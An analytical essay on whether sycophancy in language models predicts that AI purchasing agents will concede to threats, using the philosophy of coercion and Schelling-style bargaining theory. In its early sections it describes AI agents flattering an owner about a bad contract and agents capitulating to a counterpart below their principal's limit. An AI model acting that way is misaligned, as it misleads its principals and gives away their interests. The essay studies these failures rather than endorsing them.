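# Approval-seeking and conceding to credible threats in AI agents

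## Two reasons an AI agent may yield

An AI agent yields when it does or says something only because another party presses for it. It may yield to please that party or earn a good rating, or because refusing would bring a harm that the party has threatened. Researchers have written a great deal about approval-seeking in language models, mostly under the name of sycophancy. Agents that buy, sell and settle disputes will also face threats, and findings about sycophancy may not predict how they respond.

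Suppose a small firm has handed its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent reads offers, writes to suppliers, signs contracts and makes payments. In case A, the firm's owner likes a bad contract, which runs for three years at a price well above what other suppliers ask. The agent would call the contract bad if asked to assess it without knowing the owner's view, but when the owner insists that it is good, the agent agrees. In case B, a supplier demands 100 that the firm does not owe and threatens to spread damaging claims about the firm unless it pays, so the agent pays.

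Both cases are plausible. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents that negotiate, according to MIT Sloan (2026). *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions a service from Li's own company that argues over bills by phone for customers. Case B resembles an example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), in which Bob has left some decisions to an AI agent and a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he retreats from the local market.

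### From sycophancy to threats

This section examines the inference that language models will concede to threats because they are sycophantic and sycophancy is a tendency to yield. A threat here is a stated intention to make the target worse off unless it meets a demand. To concede is to yield to a threat in order to avoid the threatened harm.

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) make an argument of this kind about bargaining agents in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* They suggest that training an agent to be broadly agreeable gives it an incentive to concede too early or accept the other side's framing, whether or not that is good strategy. They offer this only as a possible explanation, and they are discussing ordinary haggling, where "concede" covers any step towards the other side's terms.

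Li and Shi are less cautious. They write, "Capitulation is adversarial sycophancy", and they count giving in to an ultimatum as capitulation. In their example, a buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500 for a used car, and the seller's agent accepts, although the seller had set a minimum of $12,000. Li and Shi attribute such failures to a tendency to defer to the current speaker, which models acquire in training and which also makes them sycophantic. When the current speaker is the other side, an agent that defers abandons its own side's position. A buyer who walks away does the seller less harm than a supplier who spreads damaging claims, but the argument seems to apply to case B with little change.

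Whether it does carry over depends on what exactly the tendency is, and towards whom.

### The agent and the people it deals with

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. It cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans. To make an agent that can, developers build a program around the model. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes agents in which the model does most of the cognitive work and files in ordinary language record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The program determines how the model processes those files and what the agent then does. The paper's example is a group of characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character's experiences go into a running record, and the program feeds the important ones from each day into the model, which writes a plan for the next day and can revise it as events occur.

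The purchasing agent's files would hold the owner's instructions, the budget and the correspondence with suppliers. When a message arrives, the program passes it to the model with the relevant files, the model writes a decision, and the program sends the reply or moves the money. The owner's insistence and the supplier's threat therefore both reach the model as text. They may even occupy the same position in the conversation. Chat models take turns with a user, and in the sample program that Albayaydh and Zhao print, each bargaining agent receives the other side's messages where the user's messages would normally go. This lends some support to the inference that a model might do for a supplier what it has learned to do for users.

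The two speakers nevertheless have quite different relationships to the agent. The owner is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The supplier is a counterpart, another party the agent deals with whose interests are not those of its principal. (Writers on the subject also say "counterparty", "opponent" or "non-principal".) *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic thinks its Claude models ought to behave, says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but should not represent its interests. In that document, "helpfulness" typically means helpfulness to principals.

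By this standard, the purchasing agent's fault in case A is that it called the contract good. Owners are entitled to make poor decisions about their own firms, and Askell and colleagues want Claude to voice its concerns and then respect a decision that is the user's to make. The agent could have served the owner properly by saying that the contract was bad and then signing it on the owner's instruction. The supplier in case B has no such authority over the firm's money, so any justification for paying has to come from the firm's own interest in avoiding the damage.

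Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, similarly distinguish sycophancy from their own subject, agents that leak a principal's secrets or let an opponent's misleading claims sway their decisions. They point out that the manipulation they study comes from an opposing party rather than the user, and that the agent's resulting decision harms the principal. They write about manipulation rather than threats, but in case B the pressure also comes from an opposing party.

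Who presses the agent is a separate question from why it yields. A supplier could flatter the agent into accepting a bad price, and an owner could threaten to switch to a competing product. From Case A to Case B, the party pressing the agent changes from its principal to a counterpart, and the agent's reason for yielding changes from gaining approval to avoiding a loss. The inference has to hold despite both changes. Li and Shi's argument relies on deference to whoever is speaking, so it mainly addresses the change of speaker.

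### What preference training does

In preference training, a model produces different answers to the same request, human or automated raters indicate which they prefer, and the training procedure makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it to turn a program that only continues text into one that people want to talk to.

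Raters can reward agreement even when developers don't intend them to. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), agreeing with the other person in the conversation often scores better than disagreeing, so optimising for high scores gradually teaches the model to be agreeable. Agreeable answers also look cooperative and kind, and standard measures of helpfulness don't flag them. Some researchers reject this account of the cause, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a paper on how sycophancy emerges in training, indicates. Even if the account is correct, it would not settle whether training that rewards agreement could also teach an agent to give in to threats.

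Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or defer to a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Ask Don't Tell*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it more plainly as chatbots sometimes saying what they infer the user wants to hear. In everyday English, the word implies a motive, because a sycophant praises the powerful insincerely and for personal gain. Most recent research on AI has dropped that implication, as Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues note in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), a review of 70 papers. These studies treat sycophancy as an approval-seeking pattern in a model's outputs that arises from training on human feedback. They leave open whether anything like an intention lies behind the pattern, since researchers can't observe one in most experiments.

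The same caution applies to the purchasing agent. Saying that it agrees with the owner "because" agreement wins approval means that the prospect of approval changes what it says, not that it wishes to be liked. Likewise, saying that it pays the supplier to avoid what the supplier threatens means that it would have kept the money without the threat.

Ye and colleagues warn that researchers have used "sycophancy" to describe agreeing with a user's false claim, praising excessively and withholding criticism, and that a model that resists one of these may still do another. The inference's opening premise, that language models are sycophantic, is therefore less precise than it appears, even before considering threats.

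### What sort of tendency

A claim about what makes the difference is a claim about the agent's disposition, which is how it would behave across a range of conditions, including ones that never occur. A wine glass that is never dropped is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. A single transcript in which the agent agrees with its owner therefore reveals little about its disposition. It would help to know whether the agent would still agree if the owner had asked for a frank second opinion, or had stated the same view without insisting on it. For case B, useful variations include a supplier who asks for 100 without threatening anything and one who asks for it with lavish compliments.

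"Yielding" describes what an agent does both when it seeks approval and when it concedes to a credible threat, but the two need not come from the same disposition. An employee who laughs at the manager's jokes may hand over a wallet to a mugger, but so may a colleague who never laughs at them, and few people would use the laughter to predict how either would respond to the mugger.

The inference is therefore weak because "a tendency to yield" can be read in two ways. The narrow reading is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. There is good reason to think that many models have this tendency, but nothing about suppliers or threats follows from it. The conclusion does follow if the phrase means a tendency to give way under any kind of pressure from anyone, but showing that models are sycophantic in this broad sense takes far more evidence than a record of agreeing with users. A defender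 of the inference has to show that the narrow tendency is a part or a symptom of the broad one. That could turn out to be true, but establishing it requires evidence about how models behave, beyond the fact that the word "yield" can describe both tendencies.

### Choosing an agent by its sycophancy score

The question matters in practice because a firm looking for a purchasing agent may rely on existing sycophancy tests. In one common design, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes, the model answers a question, the user objects with something like "I think it's...", and the tester records whether the answer changes. In another, the user describes a personal background and core beliefs, presents an argument, and asks the model which of two positions it supports. A third uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and counts the model as sycophantic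 if it says a writer did nothing wrong when the forum's readers had blamed that writer. *Ask Don't Tell* rewrites yes/no questions as statements, beliefs and firm convictions to test whether the model agrees more when the user sounds more committed.

All of these tests resemble case A, in that the pressure consists of what a user says about a question, a belief or a quarrel. They were not meant to resemble case B, and they involve no counterpart, no money for the model to hand over and no announced penalty for disagreeing.

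Descriptions of such tests can still sound as if they applied to a negotiator. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says its automatic classifier for sycophancy looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, maintained its positions when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. The classifier judged conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but a firm could easily read "maintains positions when challenged" as a recommendation for a purchasing agent. Holding to an opinion about someone's relationship is different from holding to a price while a supplier threatens to ruin the firm's name.

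*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for bargaining agents, counts a breach of loyalty when the agent strikes a deal worse than its principal's reservation value, the least favourable terms the principal would accept. It also records whether the agent reveals that limit or another sensitive fact after the counterpart gives a pretext for asking, and whether the agent escalates when an institution stonewalls. These measures come closer to case B because they involve a counterpart and a principal with something to lose, but disclosing a secret under a pretext is still a different act from paying under a threat.

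If the inference holds, a firm could use a sycophancy test as a cheap substitute for tests of this second sort, and a developer who reduced sycophancy could expect the agent to bargain more firmly too. If it fails, the firm might trust an agent that contradicts its owner whenever the owner is mistaken but pays any supplier who threatens it, or reject one that flatters its owner but would have kept the 100. The same risk arises with every upgrade. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a firm which replaces the model behind an agent without rechecking its negotiating behaviour may change how the agent bargains and receive no signal of the change. A lower sycophancy score for the new model could replace that check only if the inference holds.

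Sycophancy scores and concession scores would also have to be interpreted differently. Less sycophancy is better, because sycophancy by definition comes at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests, but a concession is not by definition a fault. If the supplier's claims would cost the firm thousands in lost business, an owner might well prefer the agent to pay the 100. A test that marked every payment as a failure would then penalise the agent for doing what its principal wanted.

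## Telling a threat from an offer, a warning and the loss of approval

The supplier in case B threatens the firm, while the owner in case A only insists. But the agent can also lose the owner's approval, and an owner who withdraws it after every disagreement penalizes disagreement. It helps to know whether threats and the loss of approval are different before asking whether the same disposition makes an agent yield in both cases.

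A threat is a stated intention to make the target worse off if it refuses, while an offer is a stated intention to make it better off if it does what the speaker asks. In a warning, the speaker tells the target that some action would have a bad consequence, but isn't bringing about that consequence to apply pressure. Flattery is praise meant to make the target more willing, with no condition attached. For an AI agent, "worse off" can mean that its principal loses something or that events go against the agent's objectives, whether or not the agent suffers.

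"Worse off" and "better off" are comparisons, and these definitions stay incomplete until someone says what the comparison is with.

### Nozick's two baselines

The philosopher Robert Nozick addressed this problem in his essay "Coercion" (1969), and most later philosophers have worked within his framework or argued against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. By these conditions, the supplier in case B has coerced the agent if all of the following are true. The supplier aims to stop the agent from keeping the 100. It indicates in a message to the agent that it will make keeping the money less attractive than paying. The agent finds the message credible and pays, partly to make the damaging claims less likely.

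Under Nozick's conditions, a person is coerced only if they comply at least partly because of the threat. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on Nozick's essay, describes someone who understands a threat but complies only because refusing would upset the speaker. Kiener's encyclopedia article, also titled *Coercion*, describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. Neither person is coerced by Nozick's conditions. Likewise, an AI agent that paid a threatening supplier only because it tends to please whoever writes to it would be seeking approval rather than conceding to the threat.

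Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing the proposal with the normal or expected course of events, which philosophers now call the baseline. The same proposal can be worded as "pay and I'll keep quiet" or "refuse and I'll talk", so the Stanford entry compares the baseline with whichever outcome the target likes less. A passer-by who refuses a robber comes to harm that she would not normally face, so the robber is making a threat. A customer who refuses to pay for a holiday goes without it, as she would have anyway, so the travel agent is making an offer. Some proposals combine a reward for complying with a penalty for refusing. Philosophers call these "throffers", and by this method they count as threats.

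"Expected" is ambiguous because it can mean either what people predict will happen or what others owe them. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer when compared with the predicted baseline, in which the beatings continue, but a threat when compared with the moral baseline, in which nobody beats the slave at all. When the two baselines give different answers, Nozick uses the one that the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat.

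### Objections to the baselines

Michael Gorr objected that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines diverge, it is unclear why they should matter less when the baselines agree. He would let preferences decide in every case whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. The Stanford entry replies that people can want almost anything. Workers would like wages without working, and customers would like free electricity, so on Gorr's view an employer who threatens to fire a shirker is coercing him. Gorr accepts some results of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he would count it as coercive if Smith proposed, for a fee, to give up a television habit that Jones strongly disapproved of. His view would turn most dealings between users and assistants into threats, since an agent that acts to win approval would always do better with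 unconditional approval.

Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline instead. On his account, a speaker makes a threat by proposing to leave the target worse off than it ought to be, which often means violating its rights. Nobody has a right to free electricity, so the utility company isn't making a threat. Wertheimer added a second test for coercion, that the target has no reasonable choice but to give in, because a wrongful threat can be trivial. A moral test ties coercion to wrongdoing, which is a drawback because some coercion seems justified. Kiener's example is a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer acts legitimately, yet many people would call the order coercive.

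Harry Frankfurt rejected the normal course of events as a standard altogether, according to a companion handout also called *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt would compare the proposal with what would have happened if the speaker had never intervened. By that standard, refusing someone a benefit is usually not a threat. It becomes one when the speaker has the other person in his power, which requires that the person cannot easily get the benefit elsewhere, needs it to avoid becoming seriously worse off, and is asked an unfair price for it.

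Other philosophers define coercion without baselines. Joel Feinberg judged coercion by how much pressure the target feels, so he had to accept that a very tempting offer can coerce, as can a threat to pat someone on the back if that person is terrified of it. *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) groups most work since Nozick under the heading of "pressure" and instead ties coercion to the power to enforce decisions, with force and violence as the model. On this account, a user's displeasure would hardly count as coercion, though an operator's power to shut an agent down might.

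None of these proposals has settled the argument. Wertheimer accepted that different baselines suit different questions, and for AI agents the practical approach is to state which baseline a judgment depends on.

### Warnings

Threats and warnings can use the same words, and Nozick separates them by the speaker's reasons. Suppose an employer tells its workers that it will close the business if they vote for a union. If it would rather stay open, or does not care either way, and commits itself to closing in order to sway the vote, it is making a threat. If it would close anyway and says so only to inform them, it is giving a warning. A harder case is an employer that would close anyway but says so to sway the vote. Nozick compares this to a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. She tells him this to make him work, but deterring laziness is not her reason for failing him,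 so Nozick concludes that she is only warning him. Critics can reply that this makes the distinction unstable, since the announcement itself applies pressure.

The economist Schelling (1980), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, noticed that some so-called threats only report the speaker's own incentives. A firm that says it will cut its price if a competitor does may just be describing what would then be profitable. In a later chapter of the same book, *The Strategy of Conflict*, he reserves "threat" for a statement that the speaker will do something they would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. By this definition, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, and telling him that you will shoot is a threat. The definition suits Schelling's interest in credibility and commitment, but it is too narrow for case B, where the firm faces the same demand and the same damage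 whether the supplier would hate spreading the claims or enjoy it.

An agent that changes its plan because it learned something true from a warning is responding to information rather than yielding. It would have made the same change if it had found the information in a file.

### Who pays, and when

Schelling also pointed out that someone who promises a reward has to provide it when the promise works, whereas someone who threatens a penalty has to go to the trouble of inflicting it only when the threat fails.

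Suppose the supplier wants the purchasing agent to sign a contract and believes that a promise and a threat would each have a 90% chance of working. If it promises a discount worth 40, its expected cost is 0.9 × 40 = 36. If it threatens to do something that would cost it 40 to carry out, its expected cost is 0.1 × 40 = 4. In general, if p is the chance that the target yields, promising a reward of R has an expected cost of pR, and threatening an act that costs C to carry out has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. If the chance of success stayed the same, doubling the discount would add 36 to the expected cost, while doubling the cost of the threatened act would add only 4. This is why Schelling regards an oversized threat as superfluous rather than expensive, provided that its size does not make it hard to believe. He allows for exceptions, because some threats cost money to prepare and a threat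 can be carried out by accident before the target has a chance to comply.

Flattery follows neither pattern, because it takes the same effort whether p is high or low. If the supplier opens with three paragraphs about the agent's professionalism, it has made that effort before the agent decides anything, and it cannot take the compliments back after a refusal. The compliments therefore do not change what the agent or its firm stands to gain or lose by refusing, as a threat or an offer would. Flattery has to work in some other way, perhaps by making the target feel well disposed towards the speaker or, in a language model, by setting a tone that makes agreement the likelier continuation.

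In case A, any flattery comes from the agent, when it praises a bad contract, and not from the owner. The agent may be influenced by approval that it has yet to receive and that depends on its answer. This makes the approval more like an offer than like flattery, even if the owner never states any terms. Approval-seeking accommodation is mostly a response to a reward that the agent expects, and flattery from the other party is only one thing that might encourage it.

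Schelling's asymmetry does little to distinguish approval from its loss, because giving or withdrawing approval takes so little effort. Giving one star takes the same click as giving five. Schelling also concludes that it is probably best to regard "threat" and "promise" as names for different aspects of one tactic. Governments cannot make spies reveal themselves just by threatening to hunt them down, since a spy who comes forward also needs a promise of immunity. The supplier's threat similarly depends on a promise, because the agent has no reason to pay unless payment will keep the supplier quiet.

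### Ratings, departures and withdrawn praise

Consider how the definitions handle some messages that an AI agent might receive.

A colleague tells the purchasing agent, truthfully, that the tax office will reject a filing because it lacks a signature. This is a warning on either baseline, not a threat, because the office would reject the filing anyway, it is right to do so, and the colleague has no part in the decision. It would also be a warning if it came from a tax official who was only applying the rules. But suppose the official says he will reject a correct filing unless the firm pays him 50. On a moral baseline that is a threat, because the firm is entitled to have a correct filing accepted. If every official in the office demands the same bribe, the demand counts as an offer to let the filing through on the predicted baseline, which is a good reason not to rely on that baseline alone.

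A user who says "agree or I give you a bad rating" is normally making a threat on both baselines, because without the demand the user would have judged the answer on its merits, which is also what a rater ought to do. If the user gives everything a bad rating and is now proposing to make an exception, the proposal is an offer on the predicted baseline but still a threat on the moral baseline. Frankfurt held that something is not a penalty if it is reasonable to be entirely indifferent to it. If nobody reads the ratings and nothing depends on them, the user is making a pointless threat, meaning a threat to do something that the target has no reason to mind.

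Disappointment is different because the user may not be proposing anything. Someone who hears that their business plan is weak may be sad without intending to change the answer. This isn't a threat under any baseline, because the user has stated no intention to compare with the baseline. The Stanford entry stipulates that coercion excludes "mere disapproval", emotional manipulation and wheedling. John Stuart Mill used the word more broadly, writing of the "moral coercion of public opinion". He thought social stigma could be as effective as law, at least for people who depend on the goodwill of others to earn a living.

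People can also deliberately put themselves in a position where a refusal would hurt them. Schelling borrows an example from the sociologist Erving Goffman, in which street sellers adopt a line of talk that will discredit them unless the customer buys. A considerate customer may then buy to save the seller's face and avoid a scene. Schelling lists this among the ways of committing oneself to a threat, although the customer mainly wants to avoid embarrassing the seller. A user does much the same when they say they have already told their boss that the assistant agrees with them.

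When a user says they will move to another assistant, whether this is a threat depends on the baseline. If they have used this one every day for a year and would otherwise have stayed, their departure makes the developer worse off than predicted, so the statement is a threat on the predicted baseline. It is not a threat on a moral baseline, because customers owe nobody their custom. Frankfurt's comparison gives the same answer as the moral baseline, because without this user the developer would never have had the custom. That answer would change if the user were a client that a small developer could not survive without, and would stay only if the assistant falsified some accounts. If the user would leave regardless of what they said, because the assistant is no longer useful to them, they are giving a warning.

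The hardest case is a user who has always praised the assistant and now stops. If the user stops because the latest answer was poor, they have made no threat. If they say they will withhold praise until the assistant agrees, the predicted baseline makes this a threat, because the assistant could have expected the praise to continue. The moral baseline does not, because nobody owes an assistant praise for every answer. Nozick breaks such ties by using the course of events that the recipient prefers. An approval-seeking agent prefers the one with praise, so the user's statement counts as a threat.

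Nozick's examples do not settle whether withdrawing approval is a threat. In one, a man says he will turn off his hearing aid if his companion says another word. Nozick denies that this is coercion, because the companion who keeps talking loses the point of talking but is otherwise no worse off. Withdrawing praise looks similar if the agent was speaking only to please. In another example, a drug dealer who usually supplies an addict for money demands that he beat someone up instead. Nozick considers this a threat combined with an offer. The *Coercion* handout on his essay disagrees, arguing that the dealer has merely changed his terms, like a shop that raises the price of bread. The user who makes praise conditional has also changed the terms, and whether that is a threat depends on how far the agent was entitled to count on the old ones.

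A strict division between threats and approval therefore fails when someone uses approval as a sanction, by making the approval the agent usually receives depend on its next answer. An agent that gives in is then both seeking approval and avoiding a penalty, and no further fact about the user's message can settle which description is right. (Whether reward and penalty can be distinguished in preference training is a separate problem.) The original cases remain clear. The supplier's demand for 100 is a threat on either baseline, and on Frankfurt's comparison too, because the firm owes nothing and would face no damaging claims if the supplier left it alone. Unconditional compliments are not threats on any of these standards, and neither is disappointment that the user did not arrange as a sanction.

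## Credibility and commitment in a single threat

Whether the purchasing agent in case B should pay depends on how much damage the supplier's claims would do and how likely the supplier is to spread them. Suppose the claims would cost the firm 400 in lost business, and spreading them would cost the supplier 25 in staff time and legal risk. The encounter is a game with two stages. First, the agent pays or refuses. If it refuses, the supplier either carries out the threat or drops the matter.

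If the agent pays, the firm loses 100 and the supplier gains 100. If the agent refuses and the supplier drops the matter, neither side gains or loses anything. If the agent refuses and the supplier spreads the claims, the firm loses 400 and the supplier loses 25. Assume for now that the two will never deal with each other again and that nobody else learns what happened, so neither has a reputation to protect.

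### The critical risk

Conceding costs the target c for certain. Refusing costs it h if the threatened act follows, which has probability p, so the expected cost of refusing is ph. An agent that minimises expected cost therefore concedes when ph > c, or p > c/h. Here c is 100 and h is 400, so the agent should pay if it thinks the supplier is more than 25% likely to carry out the threat. Refusing costs 80 on average if that probability is 20%, so the agent should refuse, but at 30% the average rises to 120 and it should pay.

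The economist Daniel Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk and developed the idea in a series of public lectures in Boston in 1959. The first lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. According to Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the details of the calculation come in the fourth lecture. In Casselman's own example, a victim who complies loses 20, and one who resists loses 100 if the threatener punishes and nothing otherwise, so the critical risk is 1/5.

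A threat can therefore succeed even when the target thinks it is probably a bluff. An agent that sees a 70% chance of the supplier backing down still pays. The supplier can also lower the threshold by asking for less. If it demanded 40 instead of 100, the agent should pay whenever the risk is above 10%. The supplier's own cost of 25 is not in the formula and matters to the agent only as evidence about p.

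The formula treats a loss of 400 as four times as bad as a loss of 100. If losing 400 would bankrupt a firm, h should be higher and the critical risk lower. Casselman points out that Ellsberg's numbers stand for how much each outcome matters to the victim, which need not be proportional to money. Casselman adds that in real life nobody can measure this well enough to compute the threshold precisely.

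It also matters whose losses the decision-maker counts. Ellsberg's opening example was a New York bank teller who, in December 1958, read a note from a "little old lady" saying that the glass in front of her held acid and that she would throw it in his face. He handed over $3,420. As InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a reprinted column by Tim Harford, points out, the money was not his. His c was therefore close to zero, while his h was the injury to his face, so even a very small risk was enough to make him comply. In case B, the firm bears both losses. But if the developer had scored the agent on avoiding bad publicity and not on what it spent, the agent would be in a position much like the teller's, and it would give in to threats that its principal would rather it refused.

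### Why a bare threat fails

So far p has been whatever the agent happens to believe. An agent that knows the supplier's incentives can work it out by backward induction, reasoning from the last decision in the game back to the first. If the agent refuses, the supplier can either spend 25 on spreading the claims or drop the matter and spend nothing. Spreading the claims won't bring in the 100, so a supplier that cares only about money drops the matter. The agent can foresee this, which makes p zero, so it refuses. The supplier can foresee the refusal and has no reason to make the threat.

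The amount of damage doesn't affect this argument. A threat to do 40,000 worth of harm would fail in the same way, because the supplier would still be 25 better off not carrying it out. Ellsberg considered threats in general inherently implausible, because carrying them out usually leaves the threatener worse off or is irrational.

The old lady faced the same difficulty. In his column for InvestSMART, Harford suggests that a quick-thinking teller might have refused, since the old lady's best response would have been to pick up the glass and try another bank. Throwing acid would have gained her nothing and led to a longer sentence. When the police arrested her at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. But an old lady who robs banks has already shown that she is unusual, and a teller could reasonably wonder what else she might do.

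Backward induction assumes that the agent is sure of the supplier's motives, but a fairly small doubt is enough to overturn the result. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the supplier is spiteful and would spend 25 to hurt a firm that refused it. Then p is 0.3, which is above the critical risk, so the agent should pay. A supplier that isn't spiteful benefits just as much from the agent's doubt. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, a paper on nuclear crises, gives the critical risk a firmer basis by building this uncertainty into the game.

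### How a threatener commits itself

A supplier with no reputation for spite can try to change its incentives after a refusal by making a commitment. A commitment is an arrangement that makes a party carry out a stated response even when doing so would otherwise be against its interest. Suppose the supplier signs a contract to pay a third party 50 if the firm refuses and the supplier does not spread the claims. After a refusal, spreading the claims still costs the supplier 25, but dropping the matter now costs it 50. The supplier will therefore spread the claims, so p rises from zero to one and the agent should pay. If the agent pays, the supplier loses neither the 25 nor the 50.

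The penalty has to be larger than the cost of carrying out the threat, and that cost may be higher than it looks. InvestSMART cites Judge Richard Posner's point that a blackmail victim can go to the police, and has nothing left to lose by doing so once the secret is out. If the firm would report the supplier for extortion, carrying out the threat might cost the supplier 500 instead of 25, and a penalty of 50 would no longer be enough to make it follow through.

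Such contracts are also weak because, as Schelling noticed, the third party can release the supplier. The third party expects to receive nothing, since the supplier would rather spread the claims than pay the 50, so the firm could offer it a small sum to tear up the contract. The commitment holds only if the firm can't reach the third party, or if the third party's business depends on never renegotiating.

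Schelling described several other ways to commit. The threatener can delegate the matter to an agent whose pay or business reputation depends on carrying out the threat and who does not bear the losses that follow. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it has to protect its reputation for future cases. A threatener can also let a mechanism or rule decide. Schelling argued that a threat is most credible when it leaves as little room as possible for judgement about whether to carry it out. For example, a supplier could schedule an announcement to go out on Friday unless the 100 arrives first, and ensure that none of its staff can cancel it.

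Removing discretion works only if the terms are precise. If the supplier threatens "further steps" unless the firm "cooperates", the supplier can later decide that the firm has cooperated enough, and the agent knows this. For this reason, Schelling recommended tying threats to visible acts, even ones that don't matter in themselves. He also suggested splitting a large threat into a series of small ones, because carrying out a small one hurts the threatener less and can serve as a lesson.

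A threatener can stake its reputation by announcing the threat to people who will think less of it for backing down. This doesn't work if nobody else hears about the encounter. Finally, a threatener can make it impossible for itself to retreat. For example, a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the other driver to decide whether they collide. In each case the threatener gains by giving up a choice, as long as the target knows it has done so.

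Whatever the method, the supplier has to make its commitment conditional on the agent's refusal. If it bound itself to spread the claims regardless, the agent would gain nothing by paying. The contract with the third party works because its penalty applies only after a refusal. Once the agent has paid, talking would still cost the supplier 25, so in this single encounter the firm can expect it to stay quiet. A supplier that enjoyed doing harm would make a more believable threat, but the firm would have less reason to trust its promise to keep quiet.

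### How the target commits itself

The target can use many of the same methods. Suppose the firm gives its agent no authority to pay money that the firm doesn't owe, and the supplier knows this. The agent cannot concede, so the supplier has no reason to make a threat that would bring it nothing and cost 25 to carry out. According to InvestSMART, banks responded to robberies like the old lady's by introducing locks and other systems that staff could not override. Schelling gives the examples of police officers who cannot erase numbered traffic tickets and instructors at some universities who cannot change a grade once they have recorded it, so drivers and students gain nothing by threatening or pressing them.

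A firm can also limit what its agent may discuss. In Schelling's example, two countries are negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars, and one would like to threaten a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's negotiators are not authorized to consider other goods, the first country has to save its threat for another occasion. An agent with authority only over prices and delivery dates would have similar protection from a supplier that threatened the firm's reputation. Insurance can also help. If a policy covered most of the lost business and cut h from 400 to 80, paying 100 would never be worthwhile, however likely the supplier was to carry out its threat.

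Schelling warned that it does no good to show disbelief or be out of town once a committed threat has arrived. The target has to commit to refusing, and make that known, before the other side commits to the threat. An agent that would certainly refuse but looks as though it might give in will still receive threats, and its firm will suffer whenever the threatener has already committed to carrying them out.

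The table gives the result for each combination in the game with the supplier. It assumes that each side knows whether the other is committed before it decides what to do, except in the last row, where both commit before either can find out.

| Who is committed | What happens | Firm | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | The agent refuses and the supplier drops the matter | 0 | 0 |
| Supplier only | The agent pays | −100 | +100 |
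| Agent only | The supplier makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both | The agent refuses and the supplier spreads the claims | −400 | −25 |

Each side would like to be the only one committed, but both do worst when neither gives way. Schelling imagined a society in which saying "cross my heart" binds a person absolutely. Whoever says it first wins when people there bargain face to face, but if they bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives, which makes a deal impossible. Knowing this can discourage both from committing at all.

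After a refusal, both sides would be better off if the supplier could get out of its commitment. The firm would save 400 and the supplier 25. But they would disagree about how, since the supplier wants some payment and the firm wants to pay nothing. An excuse might help the supplier back down. Schelling noted that in ordinary bargaining, a party can make it easier for an opponent to concede by showing that the concession is consistent with the opponent's earlier position. For example, the firm might offer to correct an old invoice so that the supplier could say its demand had been met. An agent with no authority to settle anything could not make such an offer, which is a drawback of committing it so firmly.

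### Why targets refuse credible threats

If the supplier is fully committed and the agent knows it, the agent's only sensible choice in the game as described is to pay. Yet governments often defy threats that the other side then carries out. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* (Sechser, 2018) explains some of these refusals with a model that assumes threats are credible. In the model, a coercer demands part of something the target owns, the target accepts or refuses, and refusal always leads to war.

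If the coercer knows exactly how much war would hurt the target, it demands as much as the target would give up to avoid fighting, and the target accepts. Threats can fail when the coercer has to guess, because some targets are "tough", meaning war would hurt them less, and they refuse demands that a "weak" target would accept. The coercer can make a small demand that both kinds would accept, or risk refusal by making a large one.

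Suppose that in case B a committed supplier can choose its demand but doesn't know whether its claims would cost the firm 400 or, because the firm's customers are loyal, only 80. If it asks for 80, either kind of firm pays, assuming, as Sechser does, that a target accepts when the two options cost the same. If it asks for 400, the vulnerable firm pays, but the firm with loyal customers refuses and the supplier loses 25 carrying out the threat. If t is the chance that the customers are loyal, the large demand earns 400(1 − t) − 25t on average, which is more than 80 as long as t is below 320/425, or about 75%. A supplier that thinks the firm is 70% likely to have loyal customers should therefore still take the gamble and ask for 400, even though it expects a refusal more often than not. When the agent refuses, it fully believes the threat but judges that 80 in damage is better than paying 400.

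Sechser concludes from this that stronger coercers may fail more often, because they have less to lose from the gamble and make larger demands. His earlier work with Matthew Fuhrmann, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), is at least consistent with that. They studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to do something, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. But they explain the result differently, arguing that nuclear weapons are of little use for conquest and that using them to punish has serious drawbacks for the coercer. This raises the question of whether the target believes the threat, which Sechser's model sets aside.

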